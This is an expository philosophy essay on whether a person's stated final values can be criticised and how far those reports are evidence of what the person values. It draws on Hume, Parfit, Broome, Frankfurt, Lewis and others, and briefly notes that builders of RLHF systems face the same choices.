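# Whether a person's stated values can be criticised, and how far they count as evidence

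## What a value report is, and the two questions it raises

A value report is a person's own statement of what he or she values, such as a remark to a spouse, an answer on a questionnaire or a rating on a scale. Such statements raise two questions. The first is whether anybody can criticise the values themselves, or whether a person's deepest values are beyond argument. The second is how far the statement is good evidence of what the person actually values. In everyday talk, people tend to merge the two questions. Someone who says "those are my values" often means both that nobody can find fault with the values and that nobody else is in a position to say what they are.

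The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives an example from his own life in *Self-Ignorance* (2010). He says that he values family over work, and when he thinks about it, being a good father seems to him vastly more important than writing philosophy papers. Yet he leaves early for work and comes home late. On family vacations his mind drifts back to philosophy. His rising prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school, and his wife scolds him, asking whether he really believes that family is more important. He is sincere when he says it is, but he doesn't live as though it were.

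### The basic terms

A person cares about a final value for its own sake and an instrumental value as a means to something else. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why the person cares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example in which helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, which is good because it pleases them, and at some point the only answer left is "it just is."

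The same questions apply to the father, who leaves early to finish a paper. If he wants to finish it to keep the job that pays for the household, work is an instrumental value for him, and the long hours fit his claim that family comes first. If he wants his colleagues to admire him and can give no further reason, prestige is a final value for him. We can't tell from his hours alone which of these is true. His elation is better evidence, because a man who wanted prestige only for the salary would have no obvious reason to enjoy it more than his son's good marks.

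The encyclopedia's chain concerns what is good, whereas a final value, as defined above, is a fact about a person. The two can differ, since a miser may care about money for its own sake even if money is good only for what it buys.

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's *Preferences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, comparative because it ranks one option above another, and an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact. Someone who says "I value family over work" is therefore reporting a preference between two things they may value for their own sake. Preferences can show in choices, but they don't have to. For example, people prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another, although they can't choose which prize they win.

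Economists have not always accepted this picture. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. On that definition, the father's timetable comes close to being his preference, and his words to his wife are at most one more piece of behaviour. According to Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, an observer can treat a person's answer either as verbal behaviour, on a par with everything else the person does, or as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to his or her own mind. Calling the answer a report favours the second reading, because a report describes something, but it does not settle whether the description deserves trust.

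People also have what philosophers call second-order preferences, which are wishes to have, keep, lose or change a value. An addict may wish he didn't prefer smoking, and the father may wish that prestige moved him less. He can sincerely wish this while prestige still moves him most. This suggests one way a sincere report can be wrong. He may mistake the ranking he would like to have for the one he has. Schwitzgebel's less flattering explanation is that people either assume without checking that their conduct matches the values they profess, or generalise about their conduct in a self-flattering way.

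### Authority and accuracy

A value report is accurate when it matches what the person values. Authority is the standing of a value or report to settle what people should do or believe. A ruling can have authority without being accurate. For example, a referee's decision settles whether a goal counts even when the cameras show that the ball stayed out.

In the philosophy of self-knowledge, Jongepier and Strijbos (2015), in *Introduction*, draw a closely related distinction between epistemic privilege and first-person authority. Epistemic privilege means that people's beliefs about their own minds are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other minds. First-person authority is the practice of taking people at their word about themselves. On one model, the practice follows from the privilege, because people usually know their own minds and so others do not question them.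 On a rival model, each needs its own explanation. Gilbert Ryle thought that people find out about themselves in much the same ways as they find out about others, yet he considered it glaringly inappropriate to reply "do you?" to someone who says he feels pain. The sufferer is asking for something rather than contributing to general knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) includes a similar view, on which the authority of self-descriptions comes from the norms of conversation. In ordinary circumstances, anyone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with a flat "no, you don't" has misunderstood those norms. The norms seem to apply less strongly to statements about central values than to statements about pain or beliefs about the weather. The father's wife breaks no rule of conversation when she doubts him, and Schwitzgebel thinks she is right to doubt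 him.

Whether a person's values can be criticised is a separate question from whether he reports them accurately. Suppose that no argument can count against a final value. A father who in fact puts prestige first is then beyond criticism for doing so, but his statement that family comes first is still false. Now suppose that he candidly tells his wife that the applause of colleagues means more to him than his son's progress. His report is accurate, but whether he ought to care about applause that much is still an open question. His wife could object to his ranking, but no longer to his description of himself.

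The example proves the father's actual report false only if we assume, as Schwitzgebel does, that a person's values lie more in their overall patterns of action and reaction than in what they sincerely say they value. Someone who gives more weight to considered judgement can reply that the father does value family more but fails to live up to that value.

The father may also have no settled ranking to report. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff point out that preferences are often incomplete. Sometimes reflection would fill the gap in only one way, so the person has something to discover. Sometimes it could fill the gap in several ways, and sometimes the person cannot compare the alternatives at all, as with a choice between the death of one friend and the deaths of two acquaintances. If the father's ranking of family and work could go either way on reflection, he may be making one up as he answers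 his wife, and his answer does not misdescribe an existing one.

### Four meanings of "you cannot criticise my values"

The exemption claim is that nobody can rightly criticise a final value as irrational or mistaken. People who say "you cannot criticise my values" may mean this, but the sentence can express four different claims: that values are neither true nor false, that they cannot be irrational, that their holder cannot be wrong about having them, and that other people have no right to override them. Small changes to the father's case make any one of these claims true and the other three false.

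Non-cognitivism is the view that values are neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* (2013), non-cognitivists think, roughly, that moral statements have no truth conditions and that people who utter them are not typically expressing beliefs. The entry adds that most non-cognitivists today extend this to value judgements in general. Their thesis applies to "family matters more than work" but not to "I value family more than work," which is true or false because it describes the speaker.

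Even if "family matters more than work" is neither true nor false, the father may be wrong about which ranking he holds. If his absences leave a small child alone in the house, the neighbours may still step in. His values may even be irrational, just as it is irrational to resolve to spend the same evening at home and at the office, though resolutions are neither true nor false. If he cared about his son's successes in odd-numbered years but not in even ones, and could point to no difference between them, a critic could call that irrational without calling it false.

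Hume's followers defend a different exemption, which covers only the charge of irrationality. Hume distinguished reason from passion, and later Humeans built on that distinction. As Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe their position, reason can fault a preference that rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences, but it cannot fault a consistent preference that depends on no other. Someone who accepts this could still think that family really does matter more than prestige, and that a father who puts prestige first is wrong but not irrational, because he reasons flawlessly from his own preferences. Such a father could misreport his ranking as easily as anyone else, and a court could still order him to support his son.

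Another view is that people cannot be wrong about holding a value. Philosophers call people infallible about their mental states if they cannot be mistaken about being in them. According to the encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge, few if any contemporary philosophers claim this for all mental states, and a simple case shows why. Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, so she is wrong about her own attitude. A defender of infallibility can limit the claim to judgements that people reach by introspection rather than by taking someone else's word. The father is a harder case for that defender because he consults no therapist. He stops and thinks, and it seems to him that family matters more.

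Even if people were infallible about what they value, this would rule out very little criticism of their values. Jongepier and Strijbos recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Moran about a person with a kind of "self-telepathy," who has complete and perfectly reliable information about her own mental states. If the father had this ability and did value prestige most, he would always report that correctly. But his ranking could still be irrational or a false judgement about what matters, and other people might still have good grounds to act against it.

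The remaining thought is about interference, and its classic statement is in the fourth chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In matters that concern only the person himself, Mill allows others to advise and exhort him, even when he doesn't want advice, but "he himself is the final judge." The person need not judge well. Mill argues that letting others constrain people for their own good does far more harm than the errors people make against advice. So the ban on overriding a person can hold even when his values are false, irrational and misdescribed.

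Mill's protection is harder to extend to the father, though, because his wife and son bear some of the harm. Mill says that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves reproach and might justly be punished, for the breach of duty and not for the extravagance. He also allows moral disapproval of anyone who, without a good excuse, fails to show the people he lives with the consideration he owes them. His protection fits a single scholar with no dependants who works himself to exhaustion much better.

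These four claims are logically independent, but an argument for one may depend on another, as Mill's does. One of his grounds for leaving people alone is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else does. Schwitzgebel disagrees about the attitudes that matter most. He grants that people know whether they want vanilla or chocolate, but he thinks they know their central values poorly. He doubts that he knows how respectfully he treats cashiers, students and secretaries, and he suggests asking them when he is not around. If he is right, Mill loses one of his grounds but keeps at least two others: the person has the most at stake, and outsiders who interfere must rely on general presumptions that may not fit the particular case.

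### Acting on someone else's behalf

Anyone who acts for another person has to decide how much authority that person's values have and how accurately the person has reported them. Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, argue from respect for persons that policies meant to raise well-being should promote what their intended beneficiaries see as good for them. This gives people's values authority over the policy, but officials still have to find out what those values are, and a survey on which overworked fathers tick "family" may mislead them. Correcting the answers risks paternalism, which Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff observe is hard to avoid once outsiders decide which of a person's preferences count.

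Builders of AI systems face the same choices for very large numbers of people at once. Many train models on human judgements of the models' outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies an assumption that is common in the field but has been criticised for years. The assumption is that a reward or utility function, which gives outcomes numerical scores, models human preferences well, and that optimising it will produce the behaviour people want. An assistant trained on what the father says would keep his evenings free, while one trained on his calendar would fill them with work. The builders would have to decide which record to trust, and then whether the assistant should follow the ranking they found in it.

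## Arguments over whether final values can be criticised

### Hume on reason and passion

Most defences of the exemption claim go back to *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a short section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume attacks the old idea that reason and passion conflict and that people ought to follow reason. By "passion" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger.

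Hume begins with what moves people to act. He says that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects from experience. Arithmetic alone never moves anybody. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Knowing that one thing causes another moves people only if they already care about the cause or the effect. So the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason supplies none.

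If reasoning cannot stop a desire, that does not yet mean the desire is exempt from criticism. Reasoning might still reveal a fault in it, just as a proofreader with no power to change a text can be right that it contains a mistake.

To close that gap, Hume adds an argument about truth. He holds that something is contrary to reason only if it is false, and false only if it misrepresents its object. But a passion does not represent anything. His anger, he says, no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot be false, and so it cannot be contrary to reason.

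Hume allows two senses in which people can call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop once a friend convinces him that it isn't. Even then, Hume says, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. Without such an error, a preference is not contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or prefers what he admits is his own lesser good.

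If the argument works, it supports the claim that final values cannot be irrational because they are neither true nor false. It does not support the claim that people cannot be wrong about what they value. In the same section, Hume says that calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason and know them more by their effects. He also does not rule out objecting to the man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. On his account, people who are horrified by this preference are probably moved by benevolence, and they are mistaken only if they think their horror comes from reason.

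The weak point in Hume's argument is the idea that reason concerns only truth and falsehood. Resolving to spend the same evening both at home and at the office is irrational, even though the resolution isn't false. Most of Hume's modern followers accept that conflicting preferences are irrational in the same way.

### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

A popular modern statement of the Humean position comes from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. By October 2009, the forum's wiki had a page on the saying that the utility function, which scores preferred outcomes higher, "is not up for grabs" (LessWrong, *Talk:The utility function is not up for grabs*, 2009). In the page's original wording, contributor Zack M. Davis wrote that decision theory is there to help you win and doesn't specify what counts as winning. Davis also wrote that rationality cannot constrain what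 you want, except where "what you thought you wanted was logically contradictory and couldn't exist anyway" (LessWrong, *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, page history).

So the exception for inconsistent wants was there from the start. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, later added an exception for people who are mistaken about what they want. He noted that beliefs about goals can be inaccurate as well as senseless.

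Nesov's addition does not weaken the exemption claim. Someone who learns that he misdescribed his goal has corrected a belief, but his goal has not been criticised. The addition concerns the accuracy of value reports, and it counts only against the idea that people cannot be wrong about what they value.

In 2012 a reader suggested on the LessWrong discussion page that the saying was backwards, because people can have whatever utility function they like, while their probabilities follow from the ones they started with. Nesov answered that a utility function is like those starting probabilities: you can't change it, because it is part of the problem statement. The comparison shows how little the saying proves. A pupil asked to find the shortest road to a town can't answer that the town isn't worth visiting, but that is a rule of the exercise and doesn't settle whether anyone should go there.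 Decision theory also takes the goal as given, which doesn't rule out criticising the goal through some other kind of reasoning.

The exception for inconsistent wants weakens the saying more, and it is already built into the notion of a utility function. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, explains the mathematical results behind this, called representation theorems, which prove that a utility function and a set of probabilities can together represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Another is that the person must rank every pair of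 options, which, as the previous section noted, people often fail to do. The saying therefore applies only to people whose preferences already meet these conditions.

Davis's phrase "couldn't exist anyway" is true of the utility function, but the wants probably could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a woman choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive. She prefers the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue one. Each preference makes sense, but together they form a cycle.

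### The money pump

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost money. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the original stamp and thirty cents less.

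| Trade | Why she accepts | She now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers C to A | C | $1 |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | B | $2 |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | A | $3 |

She leaves with stamp A, which she brought, and $3 less. Each trade looked like an improvement to her, yet she would surely rather have A and her $3 than A alone. The criticism uses only her own preferences, including her preference for keeping her money, without anyone telling her which stamps to like.

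The argument assumes that the collector can weigh stamps and money together and that, however much she has already paid, there is always some further sum she would pay for the next swap. If she sees what the dealer is doing, she can refuse to trade and lose nothing, even though her preferences are still circular, so the lost money is at best a sign of what is wrong with them.

The encyclopedia gives two other arguments, meant to identify the problem itself. One is that preferences are supposed to guide choice, and the collector's cannot, because whichever of the three stamps she picks, she prefers another. The other comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compares preference to length. If one stick could be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, "longer" would lose its meaning, and he thinks the same of "prefers." But if Davidson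 is right, whatever the collector has doesn't count as a set of preferences, so she has no cyclic preferences to criticise. The first argument is more useful to a critic, who can accept that the collector has cyclic preferences and explain what is wrong with them.

These arguments undermine only the strongest form of the exemption claim, that no set of final values could be irrational. They don't count against any single preference. The collector can break the cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences, and the requirement to be consistent doesn't determine which.

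### Broome's objection

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Both hold that no preference is irrational on its own, but only moderates think that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Broome argues that moderates must either become extreme or stop being Humeans.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument using a man named Maurice, who chooses staying home over a trip to Rome, prefers Rome to mountaineering, and chooses mountaineering over staying home. These preferences look cyclical. Maurice replies that staying home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore treats these as two different outcomes and can rank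 all four consistently, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains.

Redescriptions like this are sometimes clearly right. Mamou gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple but, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. Nobody would call her irrational, because taking the big apple and leaving the small one is a different act from taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

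Broome worries that anyone can make the same move. If the description of an outcome always includes what the person turned down, no outcome appears in two different choices. Maurice's three choices then involve six separate outcomes in three unconnected pairs. Preferences that share no outcomes cannot form a circle, so transitivity forbids nothing. The stamp collector can likewise say that "C when I could have kept A" is not the same thing as "C when I could have had B."

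The consistency requirement regains its force only if there is some limit on how outcomes can be redescribed. Broome suggests either refusing to count two outcomes as different unless it is rational to prefer one to the other, or requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes where nothing makes a preference rational. Both proposals imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as an unexplained preference for staying home when Rome was the alternative over staying home when the mountains were, and a Humean denies this. If Broome is right, consistency has force only where something else has ruled out some preferences, and the moderate version of the exemption claim fails.

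The philosopher James Dreier replied that the person's own concerns can set the limit. As Mamou reports his view, we should ask Maurice whether he really cares that the mountains were the alternative. His choices are rational if he does, but not if he had failed to notice the circle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to the mountains, a choice he could never face. Mamou shows that this test fails. He imagines a woman who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She likes skiing better than staying home and Rome better than skiing, but going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her choices make sense, yet nothing suggests that she would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to skiing. Mamou nonetheless agrees with Dreier that the moderate Humean position withstands the objection. He argues that decision theory assumes the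 description of a problem captures whatever matters to the person, and that a separate theory should explain how people arrive at such descriptions.

That defence seems right as far as it goes. A collector who doesn't care what else was on offer can't explain away the cycle by pretending that she does. But the defence implies that anyone who does care about such things, however oddly, isn't being inconsistent, so the charge of inconsistency applies only to patterns that people would themselves disown.

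### Is consistency one more value?

The stamp collector might answer that she doesn't mind being inconsistent. If she enjoys trading stamps, $3 may be a fair price for three trades. Critics who call her irrational would then seem to be assuming a value, orderliness, that she doesn't share.

Treating consistency as just one more value that people may or may not have raises a difficulty. The blog post *A desire that thwarts decision theory* supposes that decision theory should leave people's ultimate desires alone. Decision theory must then also leave alone the desire not to maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone likes apples but cares even more about not maximising expected utility, and she is offered an apple or a banana. If only the apple maximises expected utility, taking it frustrates her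 stronger desire, so the banana is better. If only the banana does, the apple satisfies both desires, so the apple is better. If the two are tied, either choice frustrates her stronger desire, but she likes apples, so the apple is better and there is no tie. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so at least one of her options has no well-defined expected utility.

A theory that compares people's values therefore can't easily treat obedience to the theory as one of the values to be compared. The fault may lie in the theory, so this doesn't prove that the woman with the apple is irrational, but it does suggest that requiring consistency of everybody needs a better justification than a taste for order. The best available justification is that preferences exist partly to guide choice, and even that applies only to people who have a choice to make. Wedgwood goes further and argues that if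 preferences are the kind of mental state that Humeans take them to be, even perfectly rational ones need not meet the consistency conditions. On his view, rational choice aims at what is good, and the demand for consistency comes from that aim. Someone who accepts this can still use the money pump as a criticism, but must give up the exemption claim.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects Hume's starting point. People have reasons for acting as well as for believing, he says, so a desire can be irrational in a simpler way, by giving the person no reason to act on it. His most famous example is a man who cares about pleasure and pain throughout his future, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt more,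 that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he cares about the pain like anyone else. Parfit concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

The man has no false belief and chooses effective means, so neither of Hume's two exceptions applies to him. If Parfit is right, final values can be irrational.

Parfit answers those who think the case is too bizarre to teach us anything by describing cruder versions of attitudes that people really have. Many people care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines someone who cares equally about every day of the next year and half as much about every day after that. This person would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks of pain in 11 months, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. Parfit also imagines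 a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his house and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit says the arbitrary line is what makes both attitudes irrational.

He does not think most desires are irrational. In his view, nobody is irrational for loving or hating cold showers, and he calls the wish that there should be parsley on the moon "an excellent whim." He even says that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. So his argument does not show that every bad value is irrational, and a selfish person could accept all of it.

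A Humean might try to account for the example by adding a rule that people must treat like cases alike. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, observes that such a rule lets us criticise a combination of desires but not any single desire. The man could also satisfy the rule by no longer caring about future pain on any day of the week, which Chappell thinks would only make his mistake bigger.

A money pump does not explain what is wrong with him either. On Monday he would pay a dollar to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, with the agony now due that day, he would pay another dollar to move it back, losing $2 for nothing. But if the hospital does not allow changes, nobody can exploit him, and he suffers agony on Tuesday that he could have avoided, which seems a good deal worse than losing two dollars.

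Parfit later built a more direct argument on the same intuition, known as the Agony Argument. He argues that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. If reasons came only from what a person wants, someone who didn't care about future agony would have no such reason. So reasons do not come only from what a person wants. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, grants that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony and tries to explain it by desires. As Chappell describes the proposal, a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. The man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, so he has a reason on Monday to prevent it. Chappell doubts that this is enough, because it may explain why the man should act but not why he should care. The proposal also ignores what desires are about, so a future wish to be in agony,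 with no enjoyment in it, would count as much as a future wish to be free of it.

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her defence and responds to it. Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him. His preferences may change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged. His earlier and later selves then conflict, almost as though a different person took over his body once a week, and it is no longer clear that he is one person with one irrational desire. Or he may be indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street describes such a creature in detail and calls him Indy. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, rather like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it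 in the usual way, so his lack of concern beforehand begins to look quite sensible.

The blog post replies that Indy is indifferent to pain that doesn't bother him, which happens to come on Tuesdays, rather than to Tuesday pain as such. One test would offer him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. A machine would produce the Tuesday suffering and also convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about Tuesday suffering. If he chooses the intense suffering because it falls on a Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

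Indy also differs from the man Parfit described, who cares about his pain in the normal way all through Tuesday. Street's point about warring selves fits that man better and is harder to dismiss. It suggests that we are shocked partly by one self's cruelty to another, which would be a moral fault and not an irrational one. But many people would still find his choice senseless if they stopped thinking of him as two people, and neither side has much to offer beyond that intuition. For people who share the intuition, the example is strong evidence that a final value can be irrational, but it is very weak evidence for those who don't.

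### Rules about means and rules about ends

Many people who think ends can't be criticised still think it irrational not to take the means to them. Someone who wants to catch the last train but doesn't leave the house in time, though nothing stops him, seems to have gone wrong by his own standards. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that it is incoherent to hold both views, because nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends.

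The thought is that if the traveller's desire to catch the train is merely a fact about him, like his height, it is hard to see why it should require anything of him. He could leave the house, or he could stop wanting to catch the train. Chappell similarly asks why we would have a reason to pursue an end that we have no reason to want. He compares a view with only rules about means to an irrigation system with no water in it.

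Korsgaard's own explanation is based on the idea that to will an end is to commit oneself to it on other occasions too, including when one is tempted to give up. Without such commitments, on her account, there is no agent at all. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, quotes her as saying that a person who always lets difficulty or dread derail him never really wills anything, and is only moved by one desire after another.

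Her argument weakens the exemption claim by challenging the position of those most likely to hold it, people who allow criticism only of means. It doesn't establish which ends are right. An opponent can also accept her conditional and draw the opposite conclusion: if there are no rules about ends, there are no rules about means either.

Finlay tries to state the supposed rule precisely and sets two tests for it. It must be reasonable to expect people to follow it, and it must be possible to break it, since a command that nobody could disobey isn't a command. The simple version, that you ought to take the means to whatever you desire, fails the first test. A man may want to give his wife a sapphire ring and be able to get one only by stealing it, but reason surely doesn't tell him to steal. The best version Finlay finds is that anyone who intends an end, and believes that some act is necessary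 to achieve it, ought either to intend the act or to stop intending the end.

The rule that we should intend the necessary means to our ends is reasonable, but Finlay argues that nobody can break it. In his view, to intend an end is to intend to do what is necessary to bring it about, so a person who does not intend what he believes necessary doesn't really intend the end. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette may still wish that he had quit, but according to Finlay he has given up the intention by the time he lights up, perhaps replacing it with a plan to quit tomorrow. The apparent rule of reason is therefore a truth about what intending is. When we tell someone that he ought to leave now to catch the train, we are telling him what serves his end, and the "ought" comes from his desire to catch it.

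If Finlay is right, Korsgaard's argument has no basis, and the claim that final values cannot be irrational survives in a more radical form. Finlay thinks this was Hume's own view, although *Can a Humean be moderate?* credits Hume with accepting the link between ends and means. The dispute depends largely on whether people ever knowingly fail to do what they still intend. Finlay says he can't imagine the smoker doing so, but a smoker might report doing exactly that. Finlay also concedes that people sometimes overlook intentions they still have in the background, and that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one for no reason. His argument is strongest when the person believes a means is strictly necessary, which is less common than having several ways to get what one wants and picking a bad one.

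### Criticism by origin

The arguments so far concern what a person wants and how those wants fit together. Wants can also be criticised for how they arose. The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster is mainly interested in adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what a person can get. The fox is an easy case for Hume, because he has a false belief about the grapes. Elster's harder case is someone who has no false belief but has stopped wanting something because it was out of reach, without noticing the reason.

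Elster does not object to people who train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did, because they choose the change, whereas adaptation happens without the person's awareness. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. If a woman moves from the country to the city, comes to prefer the city, and still prefers it after having to move back, she has learned something about the two places. If her preference reverses with every move, it has only adapted to her circumstances.

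A bad origin does not show that a value is bad. People often acquire sensible tastes through accident or necessity, and a man who took up walking because he couldn't afford a car may be right to love it. But a bad origin can make a value weaker evidence of what is good for the person who holds it. If a woman who was never allowed to study says she has no wish to, a government can't take that as proof that the ban does her no harm. Elster's criticism therefore does little to undermine the claim that values cannot be irrational, but it counts against the idea that officials should simply accept people's existing preferences.

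The usual objection to criticising adaptive preferences is that it licenses paternalism. Someone has to decide whose preferences are adaptive, and it is generally a comfortable outsider judging people who are poor or oppressed. A wife who stays in a bad marriage because she has nowhere else to live may have weighed her options better than the official who calls her preference deformed, and if he overrules her, she loses one of the few decisions still open to her. This is a serious objection to overruling people, but a weaker one to judging that their preferences are adaptive. An official who suspects that the woman's preference is adaptive can offer her a place to live and see whether she still wants to stay, which tests her choice while respecting it.

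### Harsanyi's defence of people's own preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of deferring to people's preferences in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. His principle of preference autonomy holds that, in deciding what is good or bad for a person, the ultimate criterion can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Harsanyi was a utilitarian who wanted to add up everyone's well-being, and he used this principle to determine what to add.

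He excluded two kinds of preference. The first kind rests on factual error, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He replaced these preferences with what the person would want without such defects, which is a version of the idealised values that the next section examines. The second kind is antisocial, such as preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a sadist does not oblige anyone to help him hurt people.

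Harsanyi's two exclusions affect the exemption claim differently. A Humean can accept the exclusion for error, since it corrects beliefs and reasoning. But Harsanyi also gives no weight to a sadist's wish to cause pain, even if the sadist is well informed, calm and entirely consistent, and this criticises a final value on moral grounds. Harsanyi therefore supports the claim that others should defer to a person's values about his own life, but rejects any version that would protect the person's wishes about everyone else.

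Harsanyi may need to exclude more than malicious preferences. Parfit's man who ignores flood victims a mile and a quarter away bears them no ill will, so his preferences count in full. The adapted preferences of the woman who no longer wants to study also count in full if she knows the facts and reasons carefully. Harsanyi could exclude hers too by asking what she would want if she had grown up free to study, but then her own wants would no longer be the ultimate criterion of what is good for her.

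## Criticising values by the holder's own standards

Harsanyi corrected people's preferences by asking what they would want without their mistakes. This approach suits anyone who accepts Hume's argument, because the critic can point out that a value's holder wishes he didn't have it, or would drop it if he knew more, without calling the value bad. The money pump also relies on people's own preferences, but it leaves open which preference they should give up. Their wishes about their own values, or the values they would have after more thought, might settle that.

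### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

The best-known example of someone at odds with his own desires comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, reprinted in the collection *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Two men have the same drug addiction, and both always give in to it. One hates his craving and struggles against it every time. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. The other addict may also feel torn, and may plan carefully how to get his next dose, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and says that animals and very young children are wantons too.

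People can also wish for a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly put it out of his reach before the craving begins.

In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict's wish makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own," so the addict can say that the force driving him to the drug isn't his. A friend who criticises the craving is then taking the addict's side. But Frankfurt's theory is about which desires belong to a person, and those desires can still be foolish. He says in a footnote that people may be capricious and irresponsible in forming wishes like the addict's, and that these wishes express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

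It is also unclear how much the higher-order wish adds. The addict presumably hates his craving because he wants to be healthy, keep his job and so on. If he stopped caring about everything the drug damages, he would probably stop minding the craving too. In that case the real objection to the craving comes from his other ordinary desires.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

The philosopher David Lewis gave such wishes a larger role. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), he defines a value as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He thinks that to value something is to desire to desire it (Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). Conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing fully enough to be acquainted with it. "We" may be a large group of people with similar dispositions or, at the limit, only the speaker.

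On this account, the unwilling addict desires the drug without valuing it. The father's report that he puts family first is also accurate on this account, however late he comes home, as long as he wants to want evenings with his family more than he wants to want his colleagues' admiration.

On Lewis's account, people can be wrong about what is valuable. The father might picture year after year of quiet evenings and no philosophy, and find that he no longer wishes to want that life. He would then have learned that this kind of family life isn't a value for him, although he used to value it.

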